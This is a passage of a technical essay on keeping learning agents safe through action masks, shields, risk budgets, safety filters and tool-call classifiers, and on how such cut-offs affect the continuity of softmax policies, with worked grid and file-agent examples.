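Computing c exactly is usually intractable, because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts with the ordinary mask and improves its estimate of c after each output by subtracting the probability of continuations that turned out to be forbidden. They prove that the algorithm converges to the correct distribution, but convergence can be slow. In one programming problem, it produced a correct solution in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, compared with 12 for the ordinary mask. In another, it produced only 69, compared with 363 for the ordinary mask, and was still far from the correct distribution after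 2,000 samples. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place and a KL penalty toward the original model. Because the rewards apply to whole outputs, training can make the model less likely to begin outputs that the mask will later restrict.

Rejection sampling does not require computing c. The software generates a complete output without a mask, discards it if it is forbidden, and tries again. The average number of attempts is one divided by the probability of an allowed output. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes this method as inefficient, which is true for a strict grammar, but when forbidden outputs are rare, the software needs few extra attempts. In the "delete everything" example, it needs 1.11 attempts on average. For harder cases, *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) proposes returning to an earlier point in the text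 after an error, as a compromise between starting again and going back only one token.

All these ways of starting again rely on the text having no effect until it is complete. That is true of a single command, but not of a series of tool calls that each take effect immediately. If an agent's third call leaves only harmful options for the fourth, it is too late to discard the third. The software therefore has to check, before allowing each call, that a harmless option will remain afterward, as a shield does.

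## Shielding: blocking actions by looking ahead

Suppose the file agent gets a new command that makes the user's folder match another folder every night. If the other folder is empty, the first run deletes every file in the user's folder, and the agent has no command to stop it. Masking the delete command doesn't prevent this loss. The designer could mask the new command too, but it is harmless when the other folder holds a full copy, so whether to block it depends on what it would lead to.

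A shield uses a model of the environment to find the losing region, the set of states from which the agent can't be sure of avoiding a catastrophe, and blocks every action that might lead there. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) traces the idea of shielding a learning agent to a 2018 paper by Alshiekh and colleagues, who required the agent to stay safe with certainty.

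### Computing a shield by hand

A robot on a grid with three rows and three columns can move up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it hits a wall. The cell C3 is a pit that destroys the robot. The two cells above the pit are icy. Whatever the robot tries to do there, it slides down one cell instead with probability 0.1.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | | ice |
| **B** | | | ice |
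| **C** | | | pit |

At first, the losing region contains only the pit. In each round, we remove every action that could take the robot into the losing region, even by a slide. We then add every cell that has no actions left.

| Round | Actions removed | Cell added to the losing region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right in C2, all four in B3 | B3 |
| 2 | Right in B2, all four in A3 | A3 |
| 3 | Right in A2 | None |

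Round 3 adds no cell, so a fourth round would change nothing. Each of the six remaining cells has at least one allowed action, and no allowed action can lead out of these cells. A robot that starts in one of them and takes only allowed actions therefore never falls into the pit.

A shield that blocked only moves that can lead straight into the pit would block only the actions from round 1. It would let the robot move right from A2 to A3, two cells above the pit, where no strategy can rule out two slides in a row. Two slides have a probability of only 0.01, but the calculation doesn't depend on how likely they are. It would give the same shield if the probability of a slide were one in a billion, and a much more permissive one if slides were impossible, because even a very unlikely transition can change what is certain in the long run.

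A shield can also enforce rules about sequences of events. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a 225-cell grid where a robot that touches a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and still be with a medic one step later. A 22-state automaton tracks how far the robot has complied. Pairing each automaton state with each cell gives 4,950 combined states, and the shield only has to keep the robot out of those where it has broken the rule.

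### Blocking before and after sampling

A shield that acts before sampling gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. This works like an action mask, except that the designer computes the list instead of writing it by hand. A shield that acts after sampling lets the agent propose an action and replaces it with a fallback if it is unsafe.

At τ = 10, if the shield blocks deletion before the file agent samples an action, the agent edits with probability 0.525 and asks with probability 0.475, the same as with the mask. If the shield instead blocks deletion after sampling and falls back to asking, all of the blocked probability goes to asking, so the agent edits with probability 0.44 and asks with probability 0.56. Sampling again until the agent proposes an allowed action gives the same probabilities as blocking beforehand.

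The fallback action also has to be safe. Doing nothing may be unsafe, since a robot that tries to stay put on the ice can slide. The grid calculation solves this problem because every cell outside the losing region keeps at least one allowed action. Moving left, for example, is allowed in all six of those cells.

Blocking after sampling can trap an agent in a loop if it was trained without the shield. Suppose the robot's goal is a coin in A3 and it always takes the shortest path. In A2 it proposes moving right, and the fallback sends it left to A1. It then returns to A2 and repeats the attempt forever. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* cites earlier studies of control systems that report such oscillations. An agent trained with the shield can learn to avoid them.

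### Thresholds at each step

Requiring certain safety keeps the robot out of A3, even though it could enter and leave immediately with a risk of only 1 percent. In some environments no state is completely safe, so the shield would allow no actions. Jansen and colleagues therefore extended shielding in 2020 to allow a limited risk.

A probabilistic shield needs β(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching a catastrophe from state s that any policy can achieve. It equals 1 in a catastrophic state. Elsewhere it is the smallest solution of

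β(s) = min_a Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · β(s′)

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. On the grid, β is 0.1 in B3, because moving left is the best option and still carries one chance of a slide into the pit. It is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in A3 and zero in the six ordinary cells.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield with a threshold θ. The shield allows an action if the agent, acting as safely as possible afterwards, would stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, the shield allows the safest action and any others whose probability of staying safe is within a small margin κ of that action's.

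This rule doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose θ = 0.01, κ = 0, the lookahead h is long, and a new coin appears in A3 whenever the robot leaves. Moving right from A2 carries a risk of 0.01, so the shield allows it. In A3, and in B3 if the robot slides there, the shield allows only the move left. Each trip therefore ends in the pit with probability 0.01. When the robot is back in A2, the shield applies the same test and allows another trip. Over 100 trips, the robot falls into the pit with probability 63 percent.

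The shield fails here because it counts only future risk, not the risk the robot has already taken. Brorholt and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the computation manageable. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that the method of Jansen and colleagues also lacks a formal guarantee and can violate safety in practice.

A short lookahead makes the problem worse. Brorholt and colleagues tested different values of h with θ = 0.05. In their crossroads environment, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe. The other gives more reward, but the agent may slip into an unsafe state. In the gravity environment, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not crash into it. The table gives averages over 100 training runs.

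| Steps of lookahead | Crossroads, unsafe episodes | Gravity, unsafe episodes | Gravity, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

On the crossroads, the shield made no difference until it could look ahead to the end of the road. By then the agent had to know which road to take, so looking ahead 75 steps was no better than looking ahead six. In a third environment, where one aircraft has to avoid another, even a lookahead of 200 steps left 8.3 percent of episodes unsafe, more than the 5 percent one might expect from θ.

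### Carrying a risk budget

A shield can limit the total risk if it keeps a record of how much risk remains. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add a number y to each state, the largest probability of a catastrophe that the agent may still incur. It starts at the limit p for the whole task. At each step, the agent chooses its action probabilities π(a) and assigns a budget v(s′) to every state that might come next. The shield accepts the choice if

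Σ_a π(a) Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) · v(s′) ≤ y, and v(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

The first condition keeps the expected next budget at or below the current one. The second ensures that the agent can always stay within the budget it receives.

Suppose the robot starts in A2 with a budget of 0.01. It may move right, because A3 needs a budget of exactly 0.01. When it then moves left, it has to reserve a budget of 0.1 in case it slides to B3. This happens with probability 0.1, so the reserve uses up 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and leaves a budget of zero for returning to A2. The robot can collect one coin, and after that the shield keeps it off the ice. Its total risk is 1 percent, compared with 63 percent for 100 trips under the threshold rule.

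A budget too small to allow the trip every time can still allow it some of the time. With a budget of 0.005, the robot may move right with probability 0.5 and otherwise stay on safe ground.

The total risk is at most p, however long the robot acts. A robot in the pit must have a budget of 1, because β is 1 there, so the probability that the robot is in the pit by a given time can't exceed the expected budget at that time. The expected budget never rises, so it is always at most p.

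Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that a policy that earns the most reward under the shield earns as much as any policy whose total risk is at most p. To achieve this, the agent has to take its budget into account, so the robot may step onto the ice on its first visit to cell A2 but not on its second.

The designer must not underestimate β. It is usually computed by value iteration, which starts with 1 in the pit and 0 everywhere else and applies the equation repeatedly. After one round on the grid, B3 has its correct value of 0.1, but A3 still has 0. A designer who stopped there would let the robot enter A3 freely. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore build the shield from an upper bound on β, which they compute with a variant called interval iteration. If some policy has a total risk strictly below p, the reward lost by this caution goes to zero as the bound approaches β.

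In the experiments, shielded agents trained with PPO stayed within risk limits ranging from 0.1 to 5 percent per episode throughout training. One task was to cross a field of lava on a grid where 4 percent of moves went in a random direction. The shortest path was too risky, so the shielded agent had to find a bridge and took much longer to learn than an unshielded one. Agents trained with two established methods, which penalize or constrain average cost during training, learned to respect the limits but failed to earn a good reward in at least one task.

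The largest task was a version of the game Pacman. The shield ignored the coins, since they don't affect whether the ghost catches the player. This simplification, called a safety abstraction, still left more than 100,000 states. The method assumes that the designer knows the exact probability of every transition that matters for safety.

### Acting on the whole distribution

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adapts the risk budget to agents that have no model of the environment. The agent instead learns a critic, which estimates the lowest expected future cost after each action. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and later costs aren't discounted, the lowest expected cost is the lowest achievable probability of a catastrophe.

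The shield changes the agent's action probabilities before sampling. If the proposed probabilities would exceed the budget x, the shield mixes them with a backup policy, which always takes the action that the critic rates as safest. Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2026), in a shorter conference paper also called *ProSh*, give the weight of the backup policy as

λ = (t − x) / (t − m)

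where t is the expected cost of the proposed probabilities and m is the cost of the safest action. Suppose the robot is in A2 with a budget of 0.002 and proposes moving right with probability 0.8. Then t = 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and m = 0, so λ = 0.75. The shield multiplies the probability of moving right by 0.25, which gives 0.2, and the expected cost is exactly 0.002. A shield that judges each action separately would have to allow the move right or forbid it.

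*PROSH* gives a small example of what this adds. With a limit of 0.5 on expected cost, the best policy picks each of two actions half the time and earns an expected reward of 0.5. Classic shielding can't find this policy because it blocks the action that can incur costs.

The guarantee depends on the critic. If its largest error is e and the agent discounts future costs by a factor γ_c, the expected discounted cost is at most

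x₀ + 2e / (1 − γ_c)

where x₀ is the initial budget. This is reasonable for limits like those in the experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which allowed a cost of 5 or 10 per episode. It is much less useful for rare catastrophes. At γ_c = 0.99, keeping the second term below one in a million requires a critic whose error never exceeds five in a billion. Discounting also reduces the cost of a catastrophe after 1,000 steps to 0.00004 of its full size. And the proof that the shield preserves the best policy covers only deterministic environments.

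The method was tested on six simulated robot tasks, with three training runs each. In the two tasks with a speed limit, the safety cost stayed below its limit throughout training. In the two tasks where the robot drove in a circle, the cost stayed below the limit after the first few steps. In the two tasks where the robot had to reach a goal among hazards, the average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread between runs extended above it. One competing method was safer on these last two tasks but earned almost no reward.

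### When the shield's model comes from data

Suppose a designer doesn't know how slippery the ice is and tests it in a simulator by moving the robot left from B3 twenty times. There is a 12 percent chance (0.9^20) that the robot never slides, in which case the estimated probability of a slide from B3 is zero. A shield built on this point estimate assigns zero risk to both icy cells and lets the robot visit them any number of times.

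Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimate with a confidence interval and plan for the worst case within it. After N trials without a slide, the upper end of a 95 percent interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/N)

For twenty trials, this is 0.17, so the robust shield would assume that B3 carries a risk of up to 17 percent, more than the true 10 percent. If the true probabilities all lie within their intervals, any policy that obeys the shield keeps its total risk below p in the real environment. As the intervals shrink, the best reward under the shield approaches the best that any safe policy can earn.

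Confidence intervals for rare events need a lot of data. After 20,000 trials without a failure, the upper end of the interval for the failure probability is still about one in 5,400, and bringing it down to one in a million takes about 3.7 million trials. The designer actually needs more than that, because the permitted 5 percent chance of error has to be divided among all the intervals. No number of trials can prove that a transition is impossible, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the designer knows either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have. The second assumption rules out catastrophes less likely than that minimum.

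They compared the two kinds of shield in six environments, with up to 20,000 samples for each state and action and an overall confidence of 95 percent. With small and moderate samples, the shields based on point estimates earned high rewards but often fell short of the required safety. The robust shields met the requirement but earned less until they had more data. In a slippery version of Pacman, the smallest samples left too much uncertainty to build a robust shield. The required probability of safety ranged from 50 percent in some environments to 99 percent in the strictest. The researchers measured safety on 15 episodes in each of three runs. This is a coarse test, because a policy that fails 2 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of completing all 45 episodes safely.

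A designer can try dangerous actions safely in a simulator. Without one, the agent has to gather the data for the shield in the real environment. Brorholt and colleagues let the agent gather this data while it learns its task, and they recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes. The designer has to know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The method builds on a shield that Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen designed for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. If the data put an action's risk between 10 and 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent, their robust shield uses the higher figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and allows it.

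A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield 5 percent of the time and choose at random from all actions. This is acceptable for a simulated aircraft, but under the same rule the file agent, which has three commands, would delete everything with probability 0.017 at each training step.

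In most of the five environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many unsafe episodes during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. But a more cautious estimate didn't always produce a safer policy. In the aircraft environment, the agent first found a mediocre route and collected a lot of data about it. The robust shield then rated this route as safer than unfamiliar ones and kept the agent on it. Frequent updates made this worse. The final policy was unsafe in 12.9 percent of episodes when the shield was updated every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0 percent when it was updated every 2,000. In the gravity environment, frequent updates helped instead, with 0 percent unsafe episodes for updates every 250 episodes and 8.2 percent for updates every 2,000.

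### When safety costs no performance

In a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Oh and colleagues prove that blocking actions during training need not make the final policy worse, though many researchers assume it does. They study safety filters, which override unsafe actions after the agent proposes them. They use the strict definition of safety from the grid example and apply it to environments that can have continuous states and actions. The safe set is the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the agent forever, and an action is safe if all its possible outcomes lie in that set.

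A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and never changes, that the safe set is not empty, and that training always starts inside it. It also assumes that rewards are bounded and that the environment's rules don't change. Under these assumptions, the agent never fails during training, and a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with the filter. If the policy it finds is within some margin of the best filtered policy, the filtered agent is within the same margin of the best safe policy.

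The last claim holds because the filter makes every policy behave safely and leaves safe policies unchanged. No filtered policy can therefore beat the best safe one, which is still available. Convergence follows because the environment and the filter together form an ordinary Markov decision process, in which an unsafe proposal has the same effect as its replacement.

The theorem compares the agent only with policies that are certain to be safe. The robot on the grid still gives up every coin in A3, however small the chance of sliding. A filter that blocks more than necessary can reduce the reward further. The theorem also makes the strong assumption that the safe set is nonempty. If every command, including every edit, has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the disk, the file agent has no safe state and the theorem doesn't apply.

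Like a mask, the filter has to stay on after training. If moving left is the fallback in A2, the agent learns that proposing "right" has the same effect as proposing "left". A softmax policy then proposes both equally often, so without the filter the agent would soon walk onto the ice.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. One used a learned estimate of how safe each state was. The other simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could then stop without hitting anything. In one task the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to drive around a circle inside a walled area. The simulation-based filter allowed no collisions in either task over five training runs. The learned filter allowed some, but fewer than either of the two methods tested without a filter. Agents with either filter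 earned at least as much reward as agents without one. Agents with the simulation-based filter earned clearly more in the circle task, where high speeds near the wall made unfiltered exploration wasteful.

These results depend on an accurate simulator and on a stopped car being safe. The file agent has a similar safe state if it can ask the user a question and wait, and if nothing it has already started can delete the files in the meantime.

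### Checking the tool calls of a language model

A language-model agent with access to a computer can issue so many commands that a designer can't model everything they might lead to. A simpler safeguard is to classify each proposed tool call as acceptable or not, and to ask the user before running any call classified as unacceptable. The safeguard's value depends on the share of catastrophic calls it misses and the share of harmless calls it stops.

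Suppose a classifier misses 5 percent of catastrophic calls and stops 1 percent of harmless ones. At τ = 1, the file agent proposes deleting everything about 33 times in a million steps, and the classifier has only a 19 percent chance of stopping every one of these proposals. It also interrupts the user about 10,000 times for harmless calls, or more than 300 times for each deletion it prevents. A user who sees that many false alarms may start approving requests without reading them.

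A classifier that checks one call at a time has the same weakness as a list of bad actions. Deleting either the original files or their backup is harmless while the other still exists, but deleting both is catastrophic.

For a narrowly defined catastrophe, though, the designer can build a real shield from a small model, just as the shield for Pacman ignores the coins. To protect the user's files, the model only has to track how many complete copies exist and whether a scheduled command will delete one of them. The losing region starts with the states that have no copy left. The first round adds the state with one copy and a scheduled deletion, since the agent can't cancel the schedule. The shield therefore blocks deleting the last copy, and it blocks scheduling the nightly synchronization with an empty folder when only one copy exists. With two copies, it allows the synchronization to be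 scheduled but then blocks the agent from deleting either copy before it runs. This protection depends on how accurately the model describes the effects of each command. If a script deletes files and the model omits that effect, the shield will count copies that no longer exist.

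## What cut-offs do to the continuity guarantee

The shield that protects the user's last backup counts copies and doesn't use the agent's action values, so an error in those values can't change which commands the agent may use. The softmax guarantee still holds for the commands that remain. But many cut-offs depend on estimates. If a shield has to estimate how risky a command is, a tiny error can add that command to the allowed set or remove it, and the policy can change abruptly.

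The results below on jumps, tapers, margins and fallbacks are original derivations, not published theorems, and they need only elementary steps.

### A fixed set of allowed actions

If the allowed set may differ from state to state but doesn't depend on any estimate, softmax on that set maximizes expected value plus τ times entropy among policies that use only allowed actions. By Dymetman's identity, any other such policy scores lower by τ times its KL divergence from the softmax policy.

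Let π be the best allowed policy for the true values Q, let π̂ be the best one for the estimates Q̂, and let v be the total variation distance between them. Under Q, switching from π to π̂ loses τ KL(π̂‖π). Under Q̂, switching from π̂ to π loses τ KL(π‖π̂). When we add the two losses, the entropies cancel:

τ KL(π̂‖π) + τ KL(π‖π̂) = Σ_a (π̂(a) − π(a)) · (Q̂(a) − Q(a))

The right side is at most 2εv, because no value error exceeds ε and the absolute changes in probability add up to 2v. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, each KL divergence is at least 2v², so the left side is at least 4τv². Therefore 4τv² ≤ 2εv, and

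v ≤ ε / (2τ)

This is the same limit as for softmax over all actions, because the proof doesn't depend on the number of allowed actions. Entropy is equally strongly concave on every allowed set, so a policy at distance v from the best one loses at least 2τv². With deletion masked at τ = 1, a value error of 0.1 still moves the file agent's policy by at most 0.05, and the probability of deletion stays at exactly zero.

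The log-ratio bound of 2ε/τ also survives, and so does the limit for reward errors, because the smoothed maximum over the allowed actions never changes by more than its inputs do. A filter that replaces each forbidden proposal with a fixed fallback action preserves both kinds of bound, since it only merges probabilities. So exact zeros are compatible with additive and even multiplicative continuity, as long as errors can't change which actions have zero probability.

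Xu needs a similar condition for an agent that combines several reward functions. The weights on these functions may vary from state to state, but they don't change with the rewards, so the limit for reward errors stays the same. Xu notes that reward-dependent weights would need further analysis.

### How far the policy jumps at a threshold

Now suppose a filter estimates each action's risk, the probability that it leads to a catastrophe, and allows the action only if the estimate is at most d. Consider an action whose estimated risk is just below d and whose probability is m. When the estimate rises past d, that probability drops to zero. Whether the filter renormalizes or uses a fallback, no other action loses any probability, so the total variation distance between the old and the new policy is exactly

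jump = m

A rule that also took probability from other actions would jump farther, so m is the smallest possible jump.

Suppose the file agent can overwrite a file in place, save a copy before editing, or delete everything, with values of 10, 9 and 0. Overwriting is a shortcut that occasionally corrupts the only copy. At τ = 1, the agent overwrites with probability 0.731, saves a copy with probability 0.269 and deletes with probability 0.000033. With a risk threshold of 0.01, the policy moves by only 0.000033 if the estimated risk of deletion crosses the threshold, but by 0.731 if the estimated risk of overwriting rises from 0.0099 to 0.0101.

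Blocking an action of probability m makes the policy jump by m and prevents the action in a fraction m of decisions. A cut-off that hardly disturbs the policy therefore also hardly changes how often the agent does harm. Lowering the temperature makes the jump larger for an action the agent prefers. At τ = 0.36, for example, the agent overwrites with probability 0.94.

Several actions can also cross together if their estimated risks depend on the same quantity. The jump is then their combined probability.

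### Token cut-offs, learned masks and shields

The top-k distribution can jump when two tokens tie for last place. With probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 and k = 2, a tiny error decides which of the two middle tokens stays. That token has a probability of 0.25/0.55, or about 0.45, after renormalization, and all of it moves to the other token if the error changes which one stays. A single swap can't move more than 1/k of the probability, because the least probable of the k tokens has at most that much. But if a hundred tokens tie and k is 50, small errors can replace all fifty tokens at once and move all of the probability.

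Top-p has a better limit, because any set it might keep holds at least p of the probability and so leaves out at most 1 − p. However many tokens change places, the jump is at most (1−p)/p, which is 0.11 at p = 0.9 and 0.053 at p = 0.95. This is still a lot for an individual token. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) argues that top-p can remove a word with a probability of up to 1 − p merely because the probabilities of likelier words already add up to p, and that even 0.01 is high in a vocabulary of 50,000.

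Changing the temperature can also make a token's probability jump if top-p or min-p is applied after temperature scaling. Suppose a model has two tokens whose scores differ by 3. Min-p with a ratio of 0.1 removes the lower-scoring token at temperatures below 1.30 but keeps it just above that, with a probability of about 0.09. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) points out that top-nσ, a rule that keeps tokens whose scores lie within n standard deviations of the highest, selects the same tokens at every temperature, as top-k does. Changing the temperature therefore doesn't cause such jumps under either rule.

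Masks that come from a classifier can cause much larger jumps in the policy. The agents that Zabounidis and colleagues trained with masks descended a staircase at least about half the time when they could. If the classifier's predicted probability that descending is valid slips from 51 to 49 percent, just past its cut-off, the policy's probability of descending drops from that level to zero.

A shield computed from estimated transition probabilities has the same problem. On the icy grid, moving right from A2 carries a risk equal to the square of the probability of a slide, so a shield with a threshold of 0.01 allows the move when that probability is 0.100 and blocks it at 0.101. If the shield requires zero risk, the set of allowed actions jumps when the estimated probability of a slide rises from zero to any positive number. If a designer recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes, as Brorholt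 and colleagues did, the allowed set stays fixed between updates, so the softmax bound holds within each period and the shield can cause a jump only at an update.

### Tapering the probability before the threshold

Any rule that keeps an action's probability at m or more right up to the threshold d, and at zero beyond it, must jump at d. If two estimates lie on either side of d, a distance h apart, the policy changes by at least m between them, so its rate of change is at least m/h. Since h can be as small as we like, the policy has no Lipschitz constant and isn't even continuous. Training the agent differently can't remove the jump, because the argument uses only the action's probabilities on either side of d.

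To restore continuity, the rule has to reduce the probability before the estimate reaches the threshold. Sparsemax does this automatically for low values, since an action's probability has already shrunk to zero when its value reaches the cut-off. For risk, a designer can taper the probability over a margin of width w. If an action's estimated risk r lies between d − w and d, the filter lets a proposal through with probability

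(d − r) / w

and otherwise takes the fallback. Below this range it always lets the action through, and above d it never does. Choosing the threshold at random between d − w and d at every step has the same effect.

The probability now falls from m to zero at a constant slope of m/w. No taper of the same width can be gentler everywhere, because any curve that falls by m over a width of w has an average slope of m/w.

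Suppose d = 0.01, w = 0.005 and the fallback is to stop and ask the user. If the estimated risk of overwriting is 0.008, the filter lets 40 percent of the proposals through, so the agent overwrites with probability 0.29 instead of 0.73. An error of 0.001 in the estimate changes this probability by 0.146. With a hard threshold, the same error could change it by 0.731. However, the agent often asks for help even when its estimated risk is within the limit.

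We can also bound the combined effect of errors in values and risks. For a fixed taper, the filter can't increase the total variation distance between two policies, so a value error of ε contributes at most ε/(2τ). If no estimated risk is wrong by more than e, each proposal's chance of getting through changes by at most e/w. Together,

total variation change ≤ ε / (2τ) + e / w

The second term is a problem when the threshold d is very small. If d is one in a million, the margin can't be wider than one in a million without affecting actions whose estimated risk is zero. The slope for overwriting is then at least 731,000. The designer can instead taper on a logarithmic scale, for example between one in ten million and one in a million. A 10 percent relative error in the estimated risk then changes the probability of overwriting by about 0.03. This works if the designer knows that the estimates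 are accurate to within a certain percentage, but that can be just as hard to establish for rare catastrophes.

The risk budget in Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' *PROSH* also tapers an action's probability as its estimated risk rises. In the earlier example, it reduced the robot's probability of moving right from 0.8 to 0.2. If the estimated risk of that move rises from 0.01 to 0.011, the probability falls only to 0.18.

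While the budget exceeds the cost of the safest action, this rule has no jump, but it also never reduces the probability of moving right to zero. At a budget of zero, the jump returns, because the probability of moving right is 0.8 if the estimated risk is exactly zero and 0 if the estimate is positive. The implementation adds about 10^−8 to the denominator of the mixing formula, which prevents division by zero but is far too small to make the rule smooth in practice.

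### Margins that keep unsafe actions at zero

Continuity alone doesn't ensure that the filter blocks the right actions. If estimated risks can be wrong by up to e, an action with a true risk just above d may have an estimate just above d − e. The designer can correct for this by lowering the threshold from d to d − e. Every action with a true risk above d then has an estimate above the new threshold, so the filter gives it zero probability.

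With d = 0.01 and e = 0.002, the filter blocks every action with an estimate above 0.008. It may therefore block an action with a true risk of 0.007, because the estimate can be as high as 0.009. It is guaranteed to allow an action only if the true risk is at most d − 2e, or 0.006. If the designer adds a taper of width 0.003 below the new threshold, an action is guaranteed to keep its full probability only if its true risk is at most 0.003. If the filter blocks overwriting when it is safe enough, and the agent saves a copy first, the agent's expected value falls by 0.731 per decision.

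If e is larger than d, the filter blocks every action, even those with an estimated risk of zero. For example, 20,000 trials without a failure still leave e far too large for a filter that requires a risk below one in a million.

Adding a margin to a hard threshold doesn't remove the jump, but it makes the jump less dangerous, because all actions with a true risk above d have zero probability on both sides of the jump. The jump can still make the agent less useful and harder to test, since a tiny change in the estimates may make it behave very differently from how it did in a test. If these problems are minor, a hard threshold with a margin may be better than a taper, which gives up more safe actions.

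*PROSH* includes a margin of this type by starting each training episode with a budget below the permitted cost. A margin of 2e/(1−γ_c), where e is now the critic's largest error, is enough to absorb the possible overshoot. With an error of 0.01, a discount factor of 0.99 and a permitted cost of 10, the agent would start with a budget of 8.

### Fallback or renormalization

A taper restores additive continuity but not the log-ratio bound, because the estimates can still move a probability to or from zero.

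For safety, though, an upper limit on the probability matters more than a lower one, and a fixed fallback preserves the upper limit. A filter with a fallback never increases the probability of any other action. Whatever errors the risk estimates contain,

π_filtered(a) ≤ exp(2ε/τ) · π(a)

for every action except the fallback, where π is the unfiltered softmax policy for the true values. At τ = 1 and a value error of 0.1, the probability of deletion can't exceed 0.000041 even if the filter wrongly rates deletion as harmless. The earlier bounds on risk over many steps therefore still apply, provided that the fallback itself is safe.

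Renormalization has no such limit. If the filter blocks overwriting, renormalization multiplies the probability of every remaining action by 1/0.269, or 3.7. If the filter also blocks saving a copy first but mistakenly allows deletion, deletion is the only command left, and its probability rises from 0.000033 to 1. With a fallback, that probability would stay at 0.000033, and the agent would almost always ask the user.

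Renormalization also makes a taper steeper near the threshold. Suppose the filter multiplies the softmax weight of overwriting by (d − r)/w and then renormalizes. At an estimated risk of 0.0095, with d = 0.01 and w = 0.005, the agent overwrites with probability 0.21, compared with 0.07 under the fallback. Both probabilities must fall to zero as the estimated risk rises by another 0.0005. In general, the slope at the threshold is m/((1−m)w), which grows without limit as m approaches 1.

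The largest jump occurs when a renormalizing filter blocks the last allowed action and switches to a fallback. Just before the switch, that action has probability 1, even if softmax gave it almost none, so all of the probability moves to the fallback at once. If the filter always sends blocked probability to the fallback, blocking an action moves only that action's softmax probability, and with a taper the policy doesn't jump at all.

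The choice of fallback must not introduce a new discontinuity. Some shields greedily choose the action with the lowest estimated risk, so a small estimation error can switch the fallback when two actions are almost equally safe. A fixed fallback avoids this if it is safe in every state.

### Continuous actions and safety filters

For continuous actions, total variation can be a misleading measure of change. In the earlier motor example, clipping put a quarter of a uniform policy's probability on a force of exactly 0.5. If the limit rises to 0.501, that quarter moves there, so the total variation distance is 0.25 even though no force changes by more than 0.001. If the filter instead sets the probability above the limit to zero and renormalizes, the distance is only about 0.0007, because the probability is spread evenly over the allowed range and the new limit adds only a thin slice to that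 range.

With clipping, it makes more sense to measure how far the chosen action moves. Clipping is the simplest case of projection, which replaces a forbidden action with the closest allowed one. If the allowed set is fixed and convex (meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points), projecting two actions never moves them farther apart.

In control theory, the set of allowed actions usually changes with the state of the system. Engineers describe the safe states with a barrier function, which is positive inside the safe region, and the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that keeps this function from falling too fast. *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés, 2023) explains that continuity matters here for safety as well as smooth operation, because the usual proof that such a filter keeps the system safe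 requires the filtered action to be locally Lipschitz. This means that near each state, there is a limit on how fast the action changes as the state changes. Without this property, the equations of motion may not have a unique solution. But it isn't always necessary, since some discontinuous controllers based on projection provably keep a system inside a convex set.

For a single constraint, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives a condition for local Lipschitz continuity: the action must influence the barrier function's rate of change in every state. Suppose a vehicle's brakes must raise that rate by 1, and a braking force u raises it by b·u. The smallest sufficient force is 1/b, which is 10 at b = 0.1, 100 at b = 0.01, and grows without limit as the brakes lose their effect.

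With several constraints, the filter can jump even if every constraint changes smoothly. Agrawal, Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity*, give an example in which an action has two coordinates, u₁ and u₂, and the agent proposes (−2, 0). The constraints are

u₁ ≤ 1 and u₁ + x·u₂ ≥ 1 + x

where x describes the state. When x is close to zero, these constraints leave a thin wedge with its tip at (1, 1). The wedge lies below the tip if x is negative and above it if x is positive. The closest allowed action is therefore near (1, 0) for slightly negative x and exactly (1, 1) for slightly positive x. At x = 0 the allowed set is a line with no interior, and the filtered action jumps by 1.

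An allowed set with an interior prevents such jumps under some further conditions, but the action can still change arbitrarily fast as the state changes. In another example by Agrawal and colleagues, some action always satisfies both constraints with room to spare, which is called Slater's condition. The second coordinate of the filter's action is x₂/x₁ when x₂ lies between 0 and x₁²/2. At x₁ = 0.01, raising x₂ from 0 to 0.00005 moves the action by 0.005, which is a hundred times the change in x₂. At x₁ = 0.0001, the action moves by ten thousand times the change in x₂. Mestres and colleagues describe an older counterexample by Robinson that shows the same thing.

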